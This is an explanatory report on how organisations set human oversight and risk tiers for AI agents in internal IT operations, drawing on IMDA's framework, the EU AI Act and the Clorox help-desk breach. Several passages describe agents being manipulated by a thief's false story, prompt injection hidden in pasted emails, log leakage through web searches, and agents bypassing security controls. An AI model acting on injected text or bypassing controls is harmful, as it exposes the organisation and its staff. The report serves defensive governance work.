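# Governing autonomous AI agents in internal IT operations: how organisations decide how much human oversight to require

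## What AI agents do in IT operations

IT operations is the work of keeping an organisation's own computer systems running, including its laptops, user accounts, networks, servers and the software its staff use. Companies have automated parts of this work for decades. Some now give parts of it to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan several steps and act through tools to reach a goal. An agent may reset a password, restart a failed service or change the settings of a live server, and it may do so with nobody watching. The organisation has to decide how much human oversight each of these actions needs.

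Most requests reach an IT department as tickets. Each ticket records one request or problem, including who raised it, what they need, who is working on it and what that person did. Many are routine, such as the password resets, locked accounts, email trouble and faulty wifi that the trade site CX Foundation (2026) lists as common. Other tickets ask for access, say to the payroll system, and somebody with authority over that system has to approve it. Monitoring software also tracks the machines and raises an alert when a disk fills up or a website slows down. If a service has failed or is failing, the alert becomes an incident, and engineers drop other work to find the cause. The same engineers also make changes to live systems, such as security patches, new firewall rules or extra storage. ServiceNow, which sells software for running this kind of work, monitors more than 12,000 applications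 and 5,000 servers for 30,000 employees of its own, according to its *Autonomous IT at scale*.

### One ticket, handled three ways

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an employee working from home cannot log in to the VPN, the encrypted connection to her company's network. She writes to the service desk that her logins have failed since she got a new phone.

A technician in first-level support, which handles simple and frequent requests, opens the ticket and checks her identity. Her account is neither locked nor expired. In the VPN log, he sees that her password worked but the second login code, from her phone, did not. Her old phone is still the registered one. He registers the new phone, asks her to try again, writes down what he did and closes the ticket. If he had found nothing, he would have passed the ticket to a second-level specialist.

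A scripted procedure does this kind of work by following fixed steps written in advance. The employee picks "VPN login fails" from a menu. The script unlocks her account if it is locked, issues a new password and closes the ticket. That may well help most people who pick that menu item, but it doesn't help her, because her password was fine. Her login fails again and she opens a second ticket. This is annoying but predictable. Anyone who reads the script can see that it won't help employees whose login fails because of a new phone, and a programmer can add a step for them.

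An agent's software gives the language model the employee's message, some instructions and a list of tools. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next tool based on that result. This repeats until the model marks the goal as reached or hands the ticket to a person. For a VPN login problem, the agent might read the words "new phone", query the account, query the VPN log and register the new device, without anyone having scripted those steps. ServiceNow's demonstration video for its service-desk agent also uses a VPN login problem, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026).

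Now suppose the message comes from a thief who has the employee's password and lacks only her phone. The thief would also claim to have a new phone. The script can't help him because it cannot register phones and ignores the story. An agent that can register phones, and that accepts the story as sufficient proof of identity, registers the thief's phone and closes the ticket as resolved.

The flexibility that lets an agent solve an employee's problem also gives it new ways to go wrong. It can misread a situation and then act competently on the misreading. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) found that an agent with a system's complete documentation often produced a plausible but false diagnosis, because documentation describes how a system should work, not how it tends to break. When the agent was given structured records of past incidents,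 linking symptom to cause to fix, its accuracy on the paper's own benchmark reached 0.931. The paper reports this as a 186% improvement over retrieving fragments of text, which implies an accuracy of about 0.33 for that method. Readers can't tell from a diagnosis's fluency whether the agent had such records.

Repetition is no guarantee either. A script gives the same output for the same input, while a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Speed makes this worse. Chandra Mukhyala, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, warns that a local error by an agent can affect a company's entire infrastructure in seconds. Mukhyala, in *Why most agentic AI strategies fail in I&O*, also points to a duller cause of failure: somebody changes a command or a database layout without recording it, and the agent carries on with obsolete instructions. (Scripts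 have always broken in this way too.)

Many products therefore combine an AI model with fixed scripts. The model interprets the request and chooses a procedure, which then runs as a script. This prevents many execution errors, but the model can still make the wrong choice, such as resetting the password on the wrong account.

Organisations also have to decide which tasks justify using an agent. Gartner (2026) advises IT leaders to start with a narrow task that needs complex judgment and has no predefined outcome. ServiceNow says it took nearly the opposite approach on its own service desk, automating high-volume, low-effort tasks first. Both approaches can make sense, but a conventional script can handle a simple password reset and is far easier to check than an agent.

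### Action-space and autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for companies. It says agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user has set. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, and this distinction is more useful to anyone who has to govern an agent.

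An agent's action-space is the set of systems it can reach and what its tools and permissions let it do there. An agent that can only read a database has a smaller action-space than one that can also write to it, and an agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off test area, has a smaller one still. Agents that operate a computer and browser as a person would, by clicking and typing, have the largest action-spaces because they are not limited to individually defined tools.

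An agent's autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to act. This depends on its instructions and on how much human involvement the organisation requires. The instructions may prescribe every step or leave the plan open, and human involvement can range from approving every action to checking afterwards.

The two vary separately, as four invented agents show.

| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
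|---|---|---|
| **Small action-space** | Reads one application's logs in the order a checklist prescribes, then reports to an engineer | Reads the same logs, but decides for itself what to look for and when to report |
| **Large action-space** | Holds administrator rights on every live server, but proposes each command and waits for an engineer to agree | Holds the same rights and runs the commands it chooses |

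The same language model could power all four agents. The autonomous log reader may waste time, miss a fault or repeat confidential data from the logs in a report, but it cannot switch anything off. The agent with administrator rights and little autonomy could bring the whole company to a halt, and the main safeguard is an engineer who reviews each proposal carefully. A manager who considers only autonomy would wrongly judge the log reader to be the riskier of the two.

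### Three kinds of deployment

Service-desk agents have the least power of the AI agents now sold for IT operations. ServiceNow's "Level 1 Service Desk AI Specialist", launched in February 2026, uses help articles and past incidents to diagnose and resolve common requests such as password resets, software access and network trouble. According to *The IT Help Desk Bot That Won't Make Stuff Up* (2026), its main safety feature is that it passes unresolved tickets to a person instead of guessing.

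In its press release of 26 February, ServiceNow (2026) wrote that its suite of agents "is handling 90%+ of employee IT requests". This is a vendor's claim about its own product. The best-known version of the figure is that ServiceNow uses such agents to resolve over 90% of its own first-level tickets, but handling a request may not mean resolving it, and employee IT requests may not be the same as first-level tickets.

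In its blog post on the service desk, ServiceNow reported that as of September 2025 it resolved all first-level interactions autonomously, and that resolution time had fallen from 75 minutes to less than 10. The company does not explain why "all" became "90%+" five months later, though it may have been counting different things. Neither source gives the share of tickets that its agents closed wrongly or that employees had to reopen, which is the figure a manager deciding on oversight would most want. CX Today's *ServiceNow Launches AI That Resolves Tickets 99% Faster Than Human Agents* cautioned that the headline figures came largely from the company's internal deployment.

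Customers' figures need the same care. Fortune (2026) reported that Docusign has a target of resolving 90% of its IT tickets autonomously. In the same article, Honeywell claims that its assistant has eliminated most service-desk conversations, but that doesn't necessarily mean the problems were solved. The City of Raleigh credits ServiceNow's software with resolving 98% of "initial touchpoints", but the software does this by routing each request to the right destination, where a person or another system still has to do the work.

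Agents that diagnose and repair incidents have a wider reach. When a service fails, the agent gathers logs, measurements and recent changes from many systems, names a likely cause and, if it has permission, applies a repair such as restarting the service or undoing the last change. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), which tests diagnosis but not repair, requires an agent to identify both the faulty component and the type of fault, within 20 steps in the main experiments. It also checks whether the agent collected the evidence that the diagnosis requires, and examines correct diagnoses where some of that evidence is missing. This matters because an engineer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the agent was right by luck.

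One example that doesn't come from a vendor is DIVA, an agent run by the researchers who tested incident records as a source for diagnosis. They say it has administered the research-data repository at FIU, a university in Florida, for over six months. The repository is small compared with a company's whole network, but it is a live system with real users.

The most powerful agents change infrastructure. Many engineers now manage servers and networks through "infrastructure as code", in which they describe the setup they want in text files and software builds or alters the live systems to match. An agent can write those files. It can also correct "drift", which occurs when somebody changes a live system by hand and the files no longer describe it. One file may govern hundreds of machines, so one bad line can affect all of them. Itential (2026), a vendor of such agents, cites Gartner's term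 "hallucinated configurations" for code that looks right but does not fit the environment where it will run. The damage that Mukhyala describes mostly involves infrastructure agents that use up a region's entire allowance of computing resources, bypass security controls or set off a chain of outages.

### How widespread agents are

Adoption figures range from 15% to 60%, mainly because they measure different things. In a survey of 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) found that only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that need no human oversight. IDC's *An IT tech leader's guide through the agentic pivot* (2025) reports that 42% of enterprises have AI agents in production, but that figure covers every business function and any degree of autonomy. A March 2026 Gartner article, published in Japanese translation by @IT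 as *エージェント型AIでITインフラ運用は転換期に 担当部署の役割は大きく変化*, reports that 60% of companies are piloting or deploying agents within software they already own.

The larger adoption figures also include many agents that do only simple work. *Why the future of IT operations is autonomous* (DQ Channels) reports on a study of more than 500 large enterprises by the IT services company Infosys and HFS Research. Half of the enterprises saw measurable outcomes from agents in IT operations, but 60% said their most advanced agents still did simple, rules-based tasks that a script could do. Infosys sells this kind of automation, so the second result is more credible than the first. Results for AI in infrastructure work generally, with or without agents, are mixed. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in late 2025 and found that 28% of projects fully succeeded and 20% failed outright.

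Vendors and columnists often quote a Gartner forecast that 70% of enterprises will run their IT infrastructure with agents by 2029, up from under 5% in 2025. It comes from a Gartner report of 4 December 2025, *Predicts 2026: AI Agents Will Transform IT Infrastructure and Operations*, which PagerDuty, a seller of incident-handling software, offers for download on its *Gartner® Report* page. The wording of the forecast varies by source. PagerDuty has enterprises deploying agents to "operate their IT infrastructure", while Itential has them deploying agents "as part of" infrastructure operations, a much weaker claim. Gartner's article on @IT describes the aim as semi-autonomous operation. A company could meet the weaker versions with one agent bundled with a software upgrade, and Gartner expects 60% of IT operations tools to include agents by 2028.

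Gartner may already have lowered its 70% forecast for 2029. Its 2026 report on AI in IT operations forecasts 60% by that year, up from under 10% now, according to the Croatian magazine Mreža's *AI će preuzeti četvrtinu poslova u IT infrastrukturi i operacijama*. In October 2026 Gartner issued a forecast with a stricter test, expecting 50% of organisations to use agents with minimal human involvement in IT operations by 2030. IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026) puts the 2026 figure at "nearly 0%". All of these are analysts' forecasts, and none of them measures how well the agents work. A separate Gartner forecast for 2029 also uses the figure of 70%, but for incidents. *The Infrastructure Enterprises Need to Support Agentic AI at Scale* predicts that at least 70% of organisations with agents live in infrastructure and operations will suffer a material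 service, security or cost incident, partly because they had too few controls on what the agents did while running.

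## Why internal IT work is rated lower risk, and when it should not be

Companies often rate an agent that works on their own IT systems as lower risk than one that deals with customers. IMDA's guidance gives some support for this, since one of its illustrations presents an agent confined to internal tools as safer than one that sends data to outside services. The rating matters because companies usually give lower-risk work less human oversight.

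"Internal" is shorthand for several separate arguments, and some of them are much better than others.

### The arguments for a lower rating

Internal IT work is rated lower risk because an agent's mistakes affect employees first. An employee whose laptop gets the wrong printer driver will complain to the service desk, but she won't sue or switch to a competitor. This reasoning is weaker for servers, because employees use the same servers to serve customers. If an agent takes down the order database, customers will notice soon after the sales staff do. IMDA advises companies to consider how many business processes an agent supports and how critical they are. These factors indicate the likely damage better than who raised the ticket.

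Engineers can also undo much of what an agent does by withdrawing access, restarting a service or restoring an old configuration file. Dayos, an automation company whose own IT department IMDA presents as a case study, puts password resets and access requests in its lowest tier because it considers them "fully reversible", and its agent completes them without an engineer. But reversing a setting doesn't always reverse the harm. If a thief copies files using a wrongly issued password, the company can't get those copies back by cancelling the password.

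IT departments also keep good records. An agent that works inside the ticket system is subject to its record-keeping and approval steps. OpenText, which sells software for managing IT services, calls this audit trail a company's "liability shield" in *Your AI took action. Who's accountable?* The post opens with an agent that fulfils a request without a ticket or approval, so the trail exists only if the company requires the agent to use the ticket system.

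Even a complete audit trail helps mainly after the damage has happened. Mukhyala, the Gartner analyst, writes that an agent can take thousands of actions in the time a person takes to interpret one warning. He adds that ordinary infrastructure logs record outcomes but not intent. A log might show an engineer that the agent deleted an account without showing whether the agent misread the ticket or a tool malfunctioned. Written procedures have a similar weakness, since they protect a company only if something makes the agent follow them.

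Users can prevent an agent's errors only if they know enough to spot them and see them before they take effect. Some people argue that the users of IT tools are specialists who would spot a bad answer, which is plausible for a database engineer who asks an agent about a database. But the service desk's users are accountants and salespeople who got in touch because they didn't know what was wrong. And if the agent restarts the database by itself, the engineer's expertise helps only with the clean-up. Mukhyala expects engineers' skills to decline as agents take over routine diagnosis, which would make the argument weaker the longer the agent is in use.

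The best argument for rating internal IT work lower risk is that most of it, such as freeing up disk space, involves no decisions that affect people's rights, like who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. EU law treats most IT agents leniently for roughly this reason.

### How the EU AI Act classifies IT agents

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules are for AI systems it classes as "high-risk". Some systems are in this class because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and others because Annex III of the Act lists their use.

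The list, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* page reproduces, covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of these uses as exhaustive. Resetting passwords, diagnosing outages and changing server settings are not on it, so most IT agents are not high-risk and need no exemption.

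Whether a system is classed as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider, usually the company that develops it, intends it to serve, not on its power or autonomy. An agent with administrator rights on every server and nobody watching it can therefore fall outside the high-risk class. A company also cannot take a use off the high-risk list by adding a human approver. The European Commission's draft is explicit on this point and treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

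The Act's high-risk class concerns significant risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent could bankrupt the organisation that owns it without posing any of these risks, so an IT manager shouldn't cite the Act as evidence that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

Article 6(3) provides an exemption for systems whose use is on the list. A provider can claim it if the system is intended for any one of these:

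- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption, but a system that profiles people cannot qualify. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work.

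Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also assess several linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed purpose. A company that splits the scoring of its staff among four agents would still have a high-risk system, even if each agent looks harmless on its own. The guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026, and the Commission may change them before adopting a final version.

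### Safety components and ticket routing

Two entries in Annex III could conceivably apply to an IT agent. One covers "safety components" used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. At first sight, that might include any agent that looks after a cloud provider's servers.

Under the draft guidelines, the high-risk category for critical infrastructure includes very few internal IT agents. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a "narrow gateway". For an agent to fall within it, an EU member state must have formally identified the organisation using the agent as critical, as it might a large cloud, data-centre or telecoms company. The agent must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, to prevent injury to people or damage to property. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page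 gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, and excludes trouble-ticket management and network optimisation. The draft also excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity.

The EU has since amended the Act, with the changes entering into force on 27 July 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if companies use it solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Nearly every agent in IT operations fits that description. But under Article 6(1b), a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

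Suppose a critical cloud provider hosts the dispatch software of an ambulance service and lets an agent restart the servers. A bad restart could delay an ambulance. The draft guidelines suggest that this agent is not high-risk, because it doesn't directly protect anything physical. The Commission even excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. It accepts that bad forecasts could disrupt the supply, but considers the link to any harm indirect. However, the draft predates Article 6(1b), and a court could read the new wording more broadly, so the ambulance case is uncertain.

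The employment entry is more likely to cause trouble. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor or assess workers' performance. A ticket-routing agent allocates work to technicians, but whether it is high-risk depends on the information it uses, as these invented examples show.

| What the agent does | Likely class under the draft guidelines | Reason |
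|---|---|---|
| Sends each ticket to the team that handles its topic | Not high-risk | It uses no information about individual technicians |
| Picks a technician who is on shift and holds the required certificate | Not high-risk | Availability and formal qualifications are objective criteria |
| Picks the technician with the fastest past work and the best ratings | High-risk | Behaviour determines who gets which work |
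| Ranks technicians for their manager by tickets closed per hour | High-risk | It systematically monitors performance |
| Warns a technician, and nobody else, that a reply is about to go to the wrong person | Not high-risk | It helps the worker and reports nothing to the employer |

The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a system much like the agent that rewards speed. A law firm uses it to allocate client work based on associates' turnaround times and how quickly they respond to emails, and the Commission classes it as high-risk. The Commission explains in its draft guidelines that interesting assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones can prevent it. Likewise, a service desk technician who receives only password resets will find it hard to show that she can do other work.

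Article 6(3) wouldn't exempt the speed-based router, because scoring technicians on their work is profiling. The router would probably still be high-risk even if a team leader confirmed each assignment. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* treats material influence on employment decisions as the key issue, even where a person remains formally responsible for them.

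The hardest case is a ticket router that learns from old tickets who is good at what. A database certificate is an objective criterion, but predicting from Maria's earlier tickets that she will solve database tickets well is a judgment about her ability. The draft guidelines count such predictions as profiling. On the draft's wording, this kind of routing looks high-risk, although none of the Commission's examples quite matches it and many IT managers would consider it ordinary and sensible.

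A company can also move a system into the high-risk class by accident. If it buys a router that sorts tickets by topic and then reconfigures it to score technicians, it may legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. Similarly, an agent that watches staff logins for signs of a break-in falls outside the class if the company uses it only to protect its assets, but using its findings in an appraisal would probably bring it into the class.

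The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to a ticket router that scores technicians. IT agents outside the high-risk class are still subject to data-protection law, and any company that deploys AI must take steps to help its staff understand it.

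Banks have further obligations, whatever risk class an agent falls into. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, covers their IT systems whether or not they use AI. Banks must record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to those systems in a controlled way. They must also report major IT incidents to their supervisors and manage the risks from outside IT suppliers. The bank's management body is ultimately responsible. These rules therefore apply when an agent changes a setting on a bank's internal server, even if customers never use that server.

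### What an internal agent can reach

IT agents need powerful credentials to do their work. A customer-service chatbot may be able to see one customer's order, but an agent that resets passwords can open the account of anyone whose password it can reset, which may include the finance director. Mukhyala warns that if such an agent has permanent or overly broad permissions, an attacker who takes it over can move quickly through the whole infrastructure. An attacker may not need to take over the agent if they can get it to reset the right password.

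Other departments depend on the systems that these agents touch. IMDA's examples of the disruption an agent can cause include deleting the code that runs a live product and overwhelming outside systems with requests. Mukhyala warns that an agent caught in a loop can also use up the company's computing capacity in a region within a few hours, leaving none for other applications, including those that customers use.

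A tool is called internal because of who uses it, and it may still connect to the outside world. An agent that reads support tickets will eventually read one that contains an email from a stranger, pasted in by an employee. An attacker can put instructions in that email in the hope that the model follows them, which is called prompt injection. IMDA considers agents more vulnerable to prompt injection the more they are exposed to external systems. Information can also leak out, for example if an agent looking up an error message on the web pastes part of a confidential log into the search box. OpenAI paused an internal agent deployment in 2026 after incidents.

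### The Clorox password resets

The best counterexample to the low-risk rating is an attack that involved no AI. In August 2023, hackers used password resets to get into the network of Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household products. Human staff at the IT company Cognizant, which had run Clorox's service desk since 2013, answered the calls. The case is relevant to AI agents because password resets are among the first tasks that companies now give them.

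Clorox sued Cognizant in the Superior Court of California on 22 July 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). Most of what is publicly known about the calls comes from Clorox's complaint. According to Business Today's summary (2025), the hacker phoned the service desk twice, posing as the same employee each time. On the second call he mentioned trouble with the VPN, and the desk reset the employee's password for Okta, which people use to sign in to their work applications. Clorox alleges in the complaint that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

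Clorox did have a written procedure for this. Cognitive Business News reports that the desk was supposed to direct callers to a self-service password tool, or else to check the caller's user ID and the name of their manager. After any reset it was supposed to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff did not follow the procedure. (It was a fairly weak one anyway, since a determined thief can often find out who somebody's manager is.)

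Clorox puts its losses at $380 million, including more than $49 million for repairs and hundreds of millions in revenue lost because it could not ship its products properly and shops ran out. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the disruption lasted for months. Clorox has recovered $100 million from its insurers, according to The Record. Cognizant says cybersecurity was not its job, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*.

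The case was still undecided as of the latest report. Atkins (2026), in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, reported on 25 March 2026 that a judge had dismissed the claim of intentional misrepresentation but allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. Clorox has yet to prove its allegations, and the $380 million is its own figure, which may be too high. But even a tenth of that would be $38 million, which is a lot for a type of ticket that Dayos puts in its lowest tier.

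Most of the arguments for a low rating would have applied to these calls, yet the damage reached supermarket shelves. The request appeared to come from an employee, a written procedure covered it, and the desk could have changed the password back at any time.

An agent might have done better than the help desk staff. If the software refuses to reset a password until the caller passes an identity check, charm and impatience won't get around it. But if the model itself decides whether the caller's story is convincing, the company has the same weakness as before, and it may be on a larger scale. A trick that works on an agent once will probably work again, and an attacker can try it many times without a technician becoming suspicious.

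Dayos's safeguards for its lowest tier would not be enough against such a caller. The agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it, which works well for an honest employee, but a thief would also confirm that the new password works. A reviewer audits a selection of the agent's actions biweekly, but a thief could have finished by then. Dayos may well check identities separately. If it does, the reset is low-risk mainly because of that check, rather than because it can be reversed.

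### When "internal" justifies a lower tier

A company can use "internal" as a reason for a lower tier if it can answer no to all of these questions about an action:

- Could a stranger gain anything if the agent believed a false story?
- If the action went wrong, would anyone besides the person who raised the ticket have to stop work?
- Would any serious harm remain after an engineer had reversed the change?
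- Can the agent read text from outside the company while it does this work, or send anything out?
- Does the agent score or monitor individual employees?

If the answer is yes, the company has to judge the action by its likely consequences and can no longer rate it as lower risk just because it is internal. It may still let the agent do the work.

Reinstalling a printer driver from an approved copy, at the request of an employee who has already signed in, easily qualifies for a lower risk tier. Resetting a password for a caller who says she has lost her phone does not, because a thief could tell the same story and the damage could remain after the password is changed again. If the agent can send the new password only to a phone the company has already registered, a thief gains nothing by calling, and the reset could reasonably go into a lower tier.

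## Sorting an agent's actions into risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of actions that get the same human oversight because their risks are similar. Tiers let a company leave an agent alone with printer drivers and still keep it away from the payroll system. Sorting takes six steps:

1. List every agent that can act on the company's systems.
2. List everything each agent could do with its tools and permissions, whether or not anyone expects it to.
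3. Score each action for risk.
4. Use the scores to assign a tier.
5. Name a person who answers for that decision.
6. Write down the reasons.

Listing a company's agents can be hard because employees may build them without telling the IT department. IMDA calls the result "agent sprawl" and advises companies to issue and track every agent's identity and permissions from one central system. *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Operations* (Koumpan and Dimpi, 2026), written by two IBM employees, proposes a register that records each agent's name, version, owning team, permitted capabilities, data access, environment and status.

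Singapore's financial regulator expects much the same of banks. Under its draft guidelines, as summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, banks would identify their uses of AI, inventory them, and then assess how much risk each one carries. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the regulator issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they cover AI agents.

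An agent's permissions are a better guide to its possible actions than its job description. An agent bought to unlock accounts may hold a permission that also lets it create and delete them, so all three actions belong on the list of actions to score. If nobody wants the agent to delete accounts, the company can remove its ability to do so and score one fewer action.

### Agent, use case or action

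Companies can assign a tier to a whole agent, to a use case or to a single action.

The simplest approach is to give each agent a single rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its reach and the sensitivity of its data. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier. Long-term memory is enough for a 3, so a service-desk agent that remembers old tickets would share a tier with an agent that can delete live servers. Even the service-desk agent's work on printer drivers would be in the top tier, so the company would have to slow down harmless work or ignore the rating.

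Rating the underlying language model would be even worse. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that an agent that makes irreversible payments and one that drafts internal memos belong in different tiers, even if they run on the same model.

IMDA applies its risk factors to use cases, such as handling access requests. This accounts for the purpose of the work and the data involved, which a list of technical commands leaves out. But one use case can include actions with very different risks. For example, an agent repairing a broken link between two programs first reads logs, which is usually harmless, and then changes a setting, which may not be.

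Rating individual actions suits oversight best, because a company can allow one action and block another. Each rating has to account for the action's target, since "delete files" could mean a temporary folder or the customer database. Even then, rating actions separately misses the risks of combining them. Reading a confidential log may be acceptable, and so may searching the web, but an agent that does both can leak the log. Liu and colleagues include dimensions for chained workflows and for harm that builds up across sessions, neither of which has an obvious place in a list of separate actions.

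A sensible compromise is to rate each action together with its target, then check each agent's list for pairs of actions that are dangerous together. If the company finds such a pair, it can move both actions into a higher tier or take one of them away from the agent. It should do the same for agents that work together. Liu and colleagues assign a group of agents the highest tier of any agent in it.

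### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026. Mondaq's *Singapore Slings Agentic AI With A Model Governance Framework* notes that the framework is voluntary. IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact (how bad the harm would be). The factors below are IMDA's, but most of the examples are invented to fit IT operations.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
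|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use case | Summarises the IT team's meetings | Changes settings on the payroll system |
| Sensitive data | Reads published product manuals | Reads personnel files and remembers them between sessions |
| Access to external systems | Uses only in-house tools | Sends extracts from logs to an outside service |
| Scope of actions | Can only read, or has a few fixed tools | Can write, or can operate any program on a screen |
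| Reversibility | Reschedules a meeting | Emails people outside the company |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Follows a written procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Task complexity | Copies an error code out of a ticket | Works out why three linked systems keep failing |
| Exposure to external systems | Reads a help library that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Outside provider | The company built the agent and can inspect it | A vendor runs the agent and reveals little about it |
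| System complexity | One agent works through a fixed sequence | Several agents decide together and hand over work |

External systems appear twice because they increase both the damage an agent can do, through leaks or overload, and the likelihood of prompt injection.

IMDA gives no scale, weights or cut-offs, so two careful companies could apply the same factors to the same agent and put it in different tiers. The factors may also change, as Singapore's government said in October 2026 that it was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. In the same week the digital minister, Josephine Teo, named three factors as the basis for setting limits: the sensitivity of data and systems, the degree of autonomy, and the severity and "remediability" of harm.

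"Remediability" is arguably a better word than "reversibility", which can mean either restoring the data or undoing the real-world consequences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents' awareness of risk, distinguishes between the two. The score should reflect whether the consequences can be undone.

Deleting data may still be risky even when there is a backup. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring the risks of agents, proposes default irreversibility values from 0 for reading to 1 for permanent deletion. Adding a database record that can be rolled back gets 0.20, while deleting something that can be restored gets 0.70. These values are unmeasured starting points that a company should adjust for its own backups. Still, a high value for restorable deletion makes sense, since a restore takes time and loses whatever changed after the last backup.

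Autonomy is the factor most likely to make a company's reasoning circular. Liu and colleagues give an agent the lowest autonomy score if a person must approve every action. If that score helps put the agent in a low tier, and the company then drops the approvals because the tier is low, it has removed the reason for the low score. To avoid this, a company can score each action as if there were no human oversight, choose the oversight, and then judge the remaining risk, which IMDA calls residual risk. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it can tolerate that risk.

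### How Dayos sorts its tickets

The most detailed example for internal IT work is IMDA's case study of Dayos. The company replaced its ServiceNow system with a ticketing agent built on Hero, the agent platform it sells. The agent reads every internal IT request, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. These scores determined the risk tier for each type of ticket.

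| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the list of bookkeeping accounts, corrections to how systems exchange data, failed connections between programs | Checks logs, queries connected systems and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs |
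| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

For each Tier 1 action, the agent records why it classified the ticket as it did and how confident it was. A reviewer audits a cross-section of these records biweekly, which can mean twice a week or every two weeks. The Clorox calls are a good reason to doubt that password resets are fully reversible.

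The question about human review is odd in a risk score because it has nothing to do with the harm. If people can't realistically check an action, that could be a reason to bar the agent from taking it, but it could also tempt an organisation to let the agent act unchecked. IMDA doesn't explain how Dayos combined the three answers.

The boundary between the top and bottom tiers is also unclear. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, yet giving someone access usually means changing a permission. Dayos may be distinguishing between routine access that company policy already allows and changes to the policy itself. A company that copies the scheme needs to write this boundary down, because both employees and attackers will describe their requests in whatever way gets them approved fastest.

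People scored the ticket types for risk in advance, but the agent decides which type each incoming ticket is. If it mistakes a permission change for an access request, the ticket may get Tier 1 oversight, and the audit can only catch the mistake later. Dayos (2026) says in its May press release that Hero also blocks unauthorised tool calls, whatever the agent has concluded. That would stop the agent from acting on the mistake, provided the block covers the right tools.

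The case study reports few results. Dayos retired its ServiceNow system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. IMDA reports no error rate, no count of reopened tickets and no findings from the audits. The $121,000 excludes the cost of building and running the replacement. For comparison, Dayos charges its customers $60,000 a year for Hero's starter plan.

Even the meaning of the 60% figure is uncertain. In the framework, it is the share of all tickets that fall into Tier 1, but in a June press release, Dayos (2026) says that its agent resolves 60% of Tier 1 tickets autonomously. If both figures are right, the agent resolves 36% of all tickets without an engineer. Dayos may instead have misstated the original figure in the press release. Either way, the case shows that a company can run its service desk on such a scheme, but it does not show how often the scheme puts a ticket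 in the wrong tier.

### Development, staging and production

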